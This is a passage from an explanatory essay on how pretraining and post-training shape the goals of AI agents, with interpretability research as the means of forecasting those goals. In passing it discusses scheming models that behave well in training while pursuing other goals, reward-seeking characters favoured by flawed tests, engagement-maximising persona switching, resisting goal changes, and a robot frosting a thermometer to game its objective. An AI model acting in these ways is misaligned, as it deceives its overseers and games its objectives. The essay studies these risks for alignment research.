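Misbehaviour can also increase when the training data don't suggest a bad character. Zhang and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each of a set of chemistry questions from a public forum. Both kinds of answer caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. The new training may have overwritten part of the earlier safety training. If so, pretraining matters because the model falls back on the habits it learned before safety training.

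### How fine-tuning reuses earlier features

Studies of networks' internals suggest that post-training mostly reuses what the model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite one comparison in which under 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the post-trained model. In another study, the direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters already existed in the pretrained model, where it seemed to represent helpful human professionals. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that pretrained models encode the emotional content of text as well as post-trained ones do. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

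Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive an exact rule for reuse in a very simple network. It multiplies each input feature by a coefficient and adds the results, and each coefficient comes from multiplying weights in two layers. After pretraining, the network keeps what the first layer learned, has its second-layer weights reset to a size γ, and trains on a new task until it fits the data perfectly. Many solutions fit, and the one training finds depends on a quantity for each feature d:

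s_d = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_d/c)²)) + γ².

Here β_d is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, and λ compares the initial sizes of the two layers. A larger s_d makes the feature easier to use. If two features always agree in the new data, the theorem implies they split the total coefficient in proportion to their s_d values.

Suppose two features fit the new data equally well, but pretraining gave the first a coefficient of 1 and the second a coefficient of 0. With c = 0.1 and λ = γ = 0, their values of s_d are about 2.21 and 0.40, so the first feature gets 85% of the total. With γ = 2, its share falls to 59%. If c is 10 and γ is still 0, the shares are almost equal.

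So pretraining can act as a strong prior or almost none, depending on settings that don't appear in the training data. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affected generalisation in image classifiers and in transformers (the kind of network behind language models) trained on modular arithmetic. Their theorem is about reusing input features, and nobody has derived a similar rule for characters in a large language model.

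### Agency outside the persona

Weights on characters are enough only if the characters account for the model's goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether they do. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop doing so.

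In between, the network might learn a simple mechanism for switching characters. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch to whichever character held each user's attention. The whole system would act as if it wanted engagement, even if no single character did, and an investigator who considered only the characters' goals would miss this. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude and its apparent goal to be predictable from the training process, so fit is a better guide to that goal than pretraining is.

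Their evidence doesn't settle which view is right. Outside a conversation format, post-trained models usually behave like plain text predictors. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the request as part of a code file. This counts against a hidden agent with stable goals.

A test with coin flips is harder to interpret. In one version, a user tells the model to solve a probability problem if a coin lands heads and to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue the *user's* words, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model it was built from typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50% in such tests. Post-training had therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced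 the user's part, or the network itself may have acquired similar preferences.

### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona. Networks that started with random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give non-persona agency more opportunity to develop. They did not find their model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression and not a measurement. The measured influence of graders grew across successive snapshots of o3, which shows that reinforcement learning can change what guides a model.

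The replicator equation used earlier for fit gives a rough idea of when this would matter. Suppose pretraining makes a helpful character 10,000 times as likely as a reward-seeker, and flawed tests give the reward-seeker a 0.03 advantage in fit. At a selection strength of 200, training multiplies the reward-seeker's odds by e^6, or about 400, and the helpful character remains 25 times as likely. At a strength of 400, the factor is e^12, or about 163,000, and the reward-seeker becomes 16 times as likely. In this illustrative case, doubling the amount of training could reverse a strong prior.

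If the two characters earned the same reward, this kind of selection would leave their odds at 10,000 to 1, no matter how long it continued. Repairing faulty tests therefore helps preserve whatever pretraining made likely, including any bad characters that behave well in training. Long training might also gradually change the Assistant until it no longer resembled anyone in the pretraining text. The original weights would then be a poor guide to its goals, even if no second agent had formed behind it.

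## Whether goals that are simple to people are simple to networks

Investigators write goal hypotheses in human words, such as "reach the yellow object" or "take boxes to the cold bay". The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so a goal's length in human words is a good guide to its prior weight only if the network has similar concepts. A study of maze agents shows that a human word can seem to fit an agent's behaviour while the agent is responding to something else.

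### What the maze agents had learned to detect

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek investigated this apparent preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes.

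Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. Often the agent couldn't see the object it seemed to be rejecting. They therefore built a simpler maze, always five squares by five and without dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible.

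Training an agent in this maze took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so the experimenters could train 100 agents per experiment and change only the random seed. Each agent then played the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, while a random agent took about 96, which let them distinguish a changed preference from a loss of skill. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

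Most of the agents trained on a yellow line again strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the experimenters made the test line green, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their skill. A general preference for colour over shape doesn't explain these differences, because none of the test lines was yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a computer stores a picture. Each pixel has three numbers, for the brightness of red, green and blue. Pure yellow has full red, full green and no blue. An agent could therefore find the yellow line by looking for something bright in the red channel, the green channel or both, and it would earn the same reward in each case. An agent that used only one channel, and preferred lines when it could see both objects, would choose as follows.

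| Channel used | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both and takes the line | Sees only the gem and takes it |
| Green | Sees only the gem and takes it | Sees both and takes the line |

A blue line is dark in both of these channels, which would explain why some agents struggled with it.

The maze's background textures were not equally bright in the three channels, and the experimenters suspected that this was why the red and green lines had given different results. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the two results were much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green line. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

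If the explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The experimenters compared the two preferences across agents and found an R² of 0.56, so the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Much of the apparent preference for colour or shape therefore came from the channel each agent happened to use.

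The other 44% needs a different explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because it had learned something about shape too. The agents trained on a red line split evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. This is a bigger problem for the account, because pure red is bright in only one channel.

A different random seed can change an agent's preference, and it could also produce a very unusual agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three color channels and so allows more ways to solve the task. Only one agent both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, someone who trains 100 agents has an 82% chance of never seeing one. Weights based on a count of 100 agents should therefore leave some probability for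 outcomes that never occurred among them.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn any general concept of colour or shape, and they expect more complex agents to have real preferences between the two. They also note that real images rarely contain pure colours. An explanation of one trained model's behaviour may stop being true if developers retrain it with another seed, they add, and experiments like theirs are infeasible on the largest models.

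### The case for shared concepts

Larger networks trained on more varied data may have concepts closer to ours. The researcher John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which predicts that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. He also claims, in a passage quoted in the topic guide *natural abstraction*, that these are the concepts people typically use.

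*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one observer's concepts must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world, but each may explain them with a different hidden variable, or *latent*. Each latent must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that once the latent is known, one part gives no further information about the other. Alice's latent is *natural* if she could also work it out from either part alone. If it is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whichever latent he uses. This is because anything Alice can learn from either part alone is common to both, and Bob's latent must account for everything they have in common.

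Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Two separate portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, either portion is enough to determine it, and their molecules are otherwise independent. Anyone who predicts the gas correctly must therefore have information that determines its temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee, and that approximate versions of both results hold.

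The theorem is less helpful for setting weights. It guarantees that Alice's concept can be computed from Bob's, but doesn't limit how long the computation is. Bob's latent could be a complete list of what every molecule in one portion is doing. He could calculate the temperature from this list, but some quantity Alice has never thought of might take him far fewer bits to specify. The theorem therefore justifies including a human concept among the candidates, but doesn't show that the concept is simple for the network. Some parts of the world also share no natural latent.

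### How much real networks agree

A related prediction, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, is that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the original experiment. Minyoung Huh gave captioned Wikipedia pictures to five vision models and the captions to 11 language models. Huh tested whether, when a vision model represented two pictures similarly, a language model also represented their captions similarly. The agreement rose as the models became more powerful.

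Agreement between networks doesn't establish that they agree with people, but there is separate evidence that they do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They extracted 66 underlying dimensions from the choices of people, a language model and a model that also took images. The models' dimensions, such as "animal-related", were easy to interpret and closely matched the human ones.

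The most informative study for this question, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), separates the concepts that networks share from those they don't. Mahner, Lam and colleagues recorded how 162 vision models represented 22,248 pictures of objects. They broke each model's pattern of similarities between pictures into 50 dimensions, each of which might group pictures of food, for example, or those with a certain texture. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The highest score was 0.54.

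Human raters looked at the pictures that best represented each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared. Most dimensions in the most shared group sorted pictures by the kind of object in them. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices correctly 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

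These results favour the view that networks converge on human-like concepts, but the other dimensions were just as important in the models. When Mahner and colleagues removed a dimension and measured how much of a model's pattern of similarities was lost, the loss was almost unrelated to how widely other models shared that dimension. A network's concepts therefore seem to overlap with ours but also include many important ones that we have no words for.

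Training on a narrow task seems to reduce the overlap. Networks trained on single visual tasks, such as removing noise from images, averaged between 0.05 and 0.12 depending on the kind of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models. So a robot trained only in a warehouse simulator may share fewer concepts with its developers than a general-purpose model does. Mahner and colleagues tested models built for tasks that people find useful, and they used pictures of everyday objects, so the overlap could be smaller for other models or inputs.

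### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Some of the measured convergence was an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores rise with a network's width even when two representations are unrelated. Scores also rise with depth, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples to measure the score that chance alone would produce. After they corrected for this, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement about which examples are close neighbours remained.

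In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that even this agreement is coarse. A vision model and a language model agreed on 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 captioned pictures, but on only 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, fell far less in the larger collection. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

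Researchers still disagree about how far the agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relationships across the whole collection also converge, but less so when the comparison is stricter about distances. This still means a network probably has something like "car", but its finer distinctions between cars may differ from ours.

Networks that share concepts may also use them differently. For example, two agents could both recognise a cold bay but differ in whether they pursue it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that they converged in how they processed inputs, but not in the computations that turn those inputs into actions. Models with random parameters were even more similar to each other than trained models were, so part of the similarity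 comes from shared design.

Convergence may also depend on conditions that people and networks happen to share. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that current systems converge on a picture of the world at human scale, as recorded by human instruments and theories. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares this convergence to sharks and dolphins evolving similar shapes under similar pressures. Image classifiers agree with people about apples in ordinary photographs, but a barely visible change can make a classifier identify an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions at once, the changes needed to fool them made sense to people. For example, turning a cloud into a mountain required adding a dark outline.

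This matters more for goals than for labels. An agent that pursues a goal looks for the situations that score highest, and these may be unusual ones where its concept differs from ours. A robot's concept of "cold" could match its developers' in every training building, but the robot could then find that frosting over a thermometer satisfies that concept better than refrigeration does.

One reader of the essay noted that colours that form a tight group in one coding system often don't in another. For example, red, yellow and white are all bright in the maze agents' red channel, but most people would put them in separate groups.

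### Whether greater intelligence simplifies goals

A network's concepts can also change as it becomes more capable. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has set out an argument that this could push its goals towards extreme simplicity. Intelligence involves finding patterns, which let a system store the same information in fewer bits, so more intelligent systems should have more compressed representations. A system also represents its goals, so those should become more compressed too.

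In Ngo's account, the simplest goals are ones that a system can score by adding up many small, separate pieces, without complicated limits on where or when they apply. An agent with a goal like this might try to fill the universe with copies of some tiny pattern that means nothing to people. Reward might not prevent this, because a schemer behaves well in training whatever it ultimately wants, so its goal could become simpler without changing its behaviour. Ngo compares this simplification to that of a philosopher who starts with many values and ends up caring only about total pleasure. Ngo presents the argument as speculative and doesn't claim to endorse it.

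Critics replied that compressing a goal's representation doesn't simplify the goal itself. For example, a system's goal might be to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. When it learns the concept "even", it can store this goal in fewer bits, but it still picks the same numbers.

Ngo answered that some goals don't translate neatly. "Reach the edge of the Earth" is a simple goal for someone who thinks the Earth is flat. Someone who knows it is round can express that goal only by describing an entire false picture of the world, and might instead adopt a goal that is simple in the new terms, such as going into space. Even "air" becomes harder to define once you know it is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon, because you have to decide whether slightly different mixtures count.

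A shorter description can change a goal's prior weight even if, as the critics rightly say, it leaves the goal itself unchanged. There are 252 ways to choose five numbers from ten, so a system with no useful concepts needs about 8 bits to specify any of these sets. For that system, "2, 4, 6, 8, 10" is no simpler than "1, 2, 5, 7, 10". If a system instead has a 2-bit word for "even", the first goal is 64 times as likely as the second under the prior 2^(−K). An investigator therefore needs to know which concepts the agent had when its goal formed. Concepts it learns later may shorten the description without making the agent more likely to have acquired that goal.

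There are other reasons to doubt that goals become simpler. More intelligent creatures can also represent things that others can't, and a dog's goals seem more complicated than a single-celled organism's. Too much compression makes knowledge slow to use, which is why chemists don't derive every reaction from fundamental physics. Ngo accepts this point about compression and proposes instead that intelligence makes representations more systematic, organising many details under a few principles. Ngo also finds it plausible that agents would resist changes to their own goals.

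The debate relies on thought experiments and analogies, so it gives little reason to put extra weight on goals about tiny patterns. But the flat Earth example shows why an investigator shouldn't assume that a goal with a short description in an early version of a model will still have one in a much more capable version.

### Setting weights when the vocabularies differ

An investigator can give the wrong weight to a hypothesis worded in human terms even when it seems to fit the test results. Suppose half of a group of maze agents use only the red channel, half use only the green channel, and all choose as in the table above. The investigator offers each agent a red line and a yellow gem. Half choose the gem, so the investigator concludes that half the agents want yellow things and half want lines.

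The investigator then forecasts that each agent will make the same kind of choice when the line is green. Half the agents do choose the gem, so the forecast is exactly right for the group. But it is wrong for every individual agent, because each one switches from the gem to the line or from the line to the gem. Repeating the first test would only have made the investigator more confident in the forecast.

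The word "yellow" failed here because it covered several network goals. If an investigator gives a weight of 0.3 to reaching things that are bright in the red channel, 0.3 to things bright in the green channel and 0.2 to things bright in both, then "reach yellow things" has a combined weight of 0.8. That total is useful only where all three goals lead to the same action. Otherwise, the investigator has to split the hypothesis and divide its weight among the parts.

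The warehouse robot's "cold bay" goal may need dividing too. The robot could have learned to look for a low thermometer reading, frost on the door or a blue sign, and its developers might call all of these "cold". In a building where the cold bay has a red sign, a robot that looks for a blue sign would go to a different bay from one that looks for a low reading or frost. If the robot's network treats these cues separately, "the cold bay" is too vague to count as one goal hypothesis.

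How finely to divide a hypothesis depends on the agent and the concept. The evidence that networks agree with people is best for broad categories of everyday objects, in models trained on varied data. There is less reason to trust human words for fine distinctions, for agents trained on one narrow task, or for abstract goals such as honesty, which the studies of object pictures didn't test.

An agent's goal might also have no short human description. Mahner and colleagues' uninterpretable dimensions show that networks can rely heavily on features that people can't name, though they don't show that agents pursue such things. If an investigator lists only goals with familiar names, an unnamed goal gets a weight of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it.

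Leaving some weight for unnamed goals avoids this. Suppose the investigator gives the named goals 90% of the weight in total and unnamed goals 10%. The agent is then offered four objects and chooses one that an agent with any of the named goals would choose only 5% of the time. If the investigator assumes that an agent with an unnamed goal would choose each object 25% of the time, the weight on unnamed goals rises to 36%. A second such result, in a different test, raises it to 74%.

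The 25% comes from weighting the possible choices equally, so it depends on how the investigator divides them up. A high weight on unnamed goals is also a poor basis for forecasting what the agent will do next, since it means only that the list of candidates is probably wrong. To make a specific prediction, the investigator needs candidates described using features that the network actually uses.

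## Building the weights on the network's own features

A pretrained language model already has many features before developers train it with reinforcement learning. An investigator can measure these features at that point and forecast which ones the trained agent will rely on. The procedure has four steps.

1. Look in the network for features that could guide the agent's choices. If the warehouse robot runs on a pretrained network, these might include a detector for cold-store signs and an estimate of how far away each bay is.
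2. Measure the extractability of each feature, which is how easily a classifier can read it from the network's internal representations.
3. Count how often each feature points to the rewarded action in training, and how often it points to a different one.
4. Predict which feature the trained agent will use, and give more weight to goals that depend on it.

Availability depends on the raw input, while extractability depends on how the network has learned to represent that input in earlier training. A sign that covers a few pixels is hard to pick up, but a network trained on millions of signs may still represent it clearly.

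### Measuring extractability in bits

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A probe's accuracy can be a misleading measure of extractability, because a flexible probe can score well by memorising. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict either each word's part of speech or a tag assigned to the word at random. On ELMo's bottom layer, the probes were 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% accurate on the random ones, although nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent the random tags.

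Voita and Titov count bits instead. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the network's activations for a set of examples, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob as cheaply as possible. With K possible labels and no probe, each label costs log₂ K bits. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels at this price. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

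L = t₁ log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p over all later labels.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels and Alice sends the first ten using 10 bits. If the probe learns the feature from these ten examples and gives each remaining label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 take about 14 bits, for a total of 24. If the feature is harder to learn and the probe gives each remaining label a probability of only 0.6, they take about 66 bits, for a total of 76. Because the probe becomes accurate after a few examples of an extractable feature, the labels for that feature have a short code.

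On ELMo's bottom layer, the real tags took 173,000 bits to encode and the random tags took 302,000. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Ranking the two sets of tags by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the designs, while ranking them by code length gave the right order for all ten.

These bits measure how hard it is to learn to detect a feature from a particular set of examples, and their total grows with the size of that set. They are not the length of a goal's description, so using them as K in the simplicity prior 2^(−K) would give meaningless odds.

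### Extractability against counterexamples

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of forecasting a model's behaviour from extractability. The paper starts from a puzzle about BERT, another early language model. After training on a task about which sentences imply which others, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. BERT relied on an easier cue than who did what to whom, even though probes could recover that information from its representations with over 90% accuracy.

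Lovering and colleagues call the feature that always gives the right answer the *target* feature, and one that usually accompanies it in training a *spurious* feature. They define

relative extractability = (bits for the spurious feature) / (bits for the target feature).

A ratio below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to extract. Training each probe updates the whole network, so the number of bits reflects how quickly the network itself can learn to detect the feature.

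They then trained several language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. For each pair, they varied the share of *counterexamples*, sentences with the spurious feature but not the target, from zero to 50%. The more extractable the target was, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it classified almost perfectly. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

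*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of the same idea in reinforcement learning. GPT-2 continued film reviews and earned reward for positive text when the prompt had the target feature and for negative text when it didn't. A second model judged how positive the text was.

In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a high rating, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after it. Probing gave 117 bits for the word and 207 bits for the rating, a relative extractability of 117/207, or about 0.57. The word was easier to extract, so GPT-2 should rely on it unless enough prompts paired the word with a low rating, and 5% of prompts was enough. The table compares this task with two others.

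| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits, spurious | Bits, target | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" instead of "movie" | an opening "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| a high rating | the word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| an even number of spaces | an opening dash | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |

When the target was the most extractable feature, GPT-2 handled prompts with only the spurious feature correctly even if it had seen no counterexamples.

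Counterexamples taught GPT-2 to stop relying on the spurious feature, but they didn't always teach it to use the target. Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts with the target alone, which never appeared in training. On these prompts, more counterexamples clearly helped in the rating task, but the results were mixed in the other tasks. In the task about spaces, GPT-2 seems to have learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. So an investigator who lowers the weight of a proxy goal because training contained many counterexamples shouldn't move all of the removed weight to the intended goal.

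GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and each task had only one spurious feature. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which training failed to produce a good policy. The order of the three tasks is better evidence than the percentages, which could be very different for another model.

An investigator has to calibrate the ratio on runs with known outcomes, because it isn't the odds between two goals. Suppose that in 20 earlier runs with a ratio near 0.57 and no counterexamples, the agent used the easier feature in 16. Adding one to the count for each outcome, to allow for the small sample, gives the easier feature a probability of 17/22, or about 77%. If several goals depend on that feature, they share the 77%.

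### Predicting which values will spread

These experiments concerned words, ratings and spaces. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to values, which are closer to goals. They took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models and studied how training a model on one value changes its adherence to the others.

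To find out, they trained copies of four open base models on 49 of the values, one value per copy. They did this once with pairs of better and worse answers and once with example answers to imitate. They tested the copies in 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. When a copy's adherence to another value changed, they scored a rise as a share of the largest possible rise and a fall as a share of the starting level.

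The researchers also tried to predict these scores before training. In one method, the base model writes some responses that support a value and others that oppose it, and the researchers subtract the average activations for the opposing responses from the average for the supporting ones. The difference is a direction in the network's activations for that value. If two values have similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other.

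The best methods that used activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. Even a perfect similarity measure could have reached only about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training may not be. For example, training on honesty might strengthen kindness more than training on kindness strengthens honesty.

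At a correlation of 0.05, similar wording between two values is almost useless for predicting whether one will spread to the other. This is strong evidence against setting prior weights by how alike two goals sound. The correlation of 0.45 is much better, but it leaves about 80% of the variation in ranks unexplained, so it justifies only a moderate change in an investigator's odds. The method also measures only how the network relates values that people have already named in English, so it can't reveal a value that nobody thought to include.

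Liu and colleagues also used the directions to study sets of values. They trained 64 copies of one model on six values each, then inserted text that went against those values into the copies' own earlier replies. Copies whose six values had similar directions were more likely to return to those values, with a rank correlation of 0.43. When similarity was measured from the values' descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and wasn't statistically significant. A goal hypothesis that combines several values may therefore need less weight if the network represents those values with very different directions, at least when the investigator is forecasting behaviour under pressure.

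The directions can also help decide which goals to treat as one. Liu and colleagues grouped 266 values from real conversations into four clusters, using activations from a model they had not trained. These clusters matched the effects of training better than two existing classifications did, one of which was built from the wording of the values.

### Knowledge that a model can build on

Asking a model questions can mislead an investigator about which features it has. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, show that a model can answer questions about a fact reliably and still be unable to use that fact when learning something new.

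Mehri and Schütze trained a model on new facts that built on facts it had already learned, such as that Paris is in Europe and Tokyo is in Asia. They assigned each continent a random animal, with "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and trained the model to match Paris with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra", without mentioning continents. If the model then also matched Munich with "crab", it had used what it had learned about continents to extend the new rule.

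Before this training, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's activations for each name. The probe's output is just a weighted sum of activations, so it can succeed only if the network already represents the answer in a simple form. They call the result *pre-linearity*.

Across 70 relations and 11 models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, pre-linearity strongly predicted how far the new rule would extend, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the names were in pretraining text, and how many names and answers each relation had. Recall alone had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74, much of which arose because models tend to recall linearly readable facts well.

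The models' mistakes also matched the probe's predictions more often than chance. When a model chose the wrong animal for a city such as Munich, Mehri and Schütze converted that animal back to the continent it stood for. The wrong answer was among the probe's three most likely answers in 21.5% of these errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. It was among the model's own three most likely answers in 11.5% of the errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

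Suppose developers reward a medical assistant for extra caution with patients who take a certain class of drug. If the assistant can name the class of every drug when asked, but a linear probe can't read the class from its activations, it may learn to be careful only with the drugs it saw in training. "Protect patients on this class of drug" should then get less weight than we would give it based on the assistant's answers alone. This example goes beyond the evidence, because Mehri and Schütze trained models on facts without rewards and gave them no second feature to rely on instead. They studied how far a model extends a rule it has learned, while the experiments with counterexamples tested which of two rules a model learns.

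### One training recipe, different representations

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that extractability can differ between two models even if only their random seeds differ. Measuring it once and reusing the result for every model trained in the same way would save effort but could therefore give the wrong values.

Yang and Park pretrained 278 small networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data didn't include the cities' coordinates, so the networks had to learn a map from the statements. Yang and Park then trained each network on a new task about angles between cities. Each training question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two.

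All the networks finished pretraining with nearly the same error, and their median accuracy on new questions of the kind used in the second stage was 89%. But on the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. The pretraining seed usually mattered much more than the second-stage seed.

Lovering and colleagues had found only a correlation, but Yang and Park intervened on the representations by training two poorly performing networks to copy the internal representation of one of the best. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%, whereas copying the good network's outputs left it at about 7%. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while shuffled ones had no effect. The representation therefore caused at least part of the difference in accuracy.

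The effect also appeared in two small language models from the Pythia family, each with ten public pretraining runs. In the smaller model, the worst run answered 22% of questions that required combining two facts. Copying a deep layer of a better run raised this to 40%, while keeping the model close to its own original representation raised it to only 26%.

The pattern of similarities between values varies less. Liu and colleagues compared how similar each pair of values was in different models and training set-ups, and found that the patterns had an average correlation of 0.84. Models may group the same broad values together and still differ in the details that determine how a particular rule extends, much as vision and language models match on cars in general but not on particular cars. An investigator can borrow a rough pattern from a related model but should measure the fine distinctions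 on the network that developers will train.

The same result limits what an investigator can learn from repeated training. If the investigator repeats only the second stage, starting each time from the same pretrained network, the observed frequencies apply only to agents trained from that network. The developers' next model may start from a different representation and produce different frequencies.

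### Finding features that nobody has named

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can measure only features that somebody has thought of. *Sparse autoencoders* are a way to search for features nobody has thought of. Researchers developed them in response to *superposition*, a common theory that a network represents more concepts than it has *neurons*, the individual units that make up its layers. Under this theory, each concept is a direction in the network's activations, spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts.

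A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Here b is a fixed offset, the d's are the learned directions, and each f is zero or a positive number for how strongly that feature is present. The dictionary can have many times more entries than the layer has neurons. Training minimises

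‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m),

where x̂ is the sum on the right-hand side of the first formula. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing x, and the second penalises using many features at once.

Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature most and try to describe what those inputs have in common. If one feature of the robot's network is active only on images of frosted doors, "take boxes to a frosted door" becomes a candidate goal, even if nobody had considered frost. But the features come from an approximation of the network, and changing λ or the size of the dictionary changes the list of features. Common scores for autoencoders also don't reliably distinguish between learned features and patterns that appear in a network with random parameters.

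In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and could study neurons directly. The best-known example of a tangled neuron, in an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in that classifier's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata reports that 99–100% are interpretable in a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data.

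*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on language models, reports that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time, and that short descriptions predict when they will be active. In one test, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of a model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%.

Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a partly similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron activated on seemingly unrelated texts, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but added the word "John" in both.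 Individual facts were still spread over many neurons, though those neurons usually represented related concepts.

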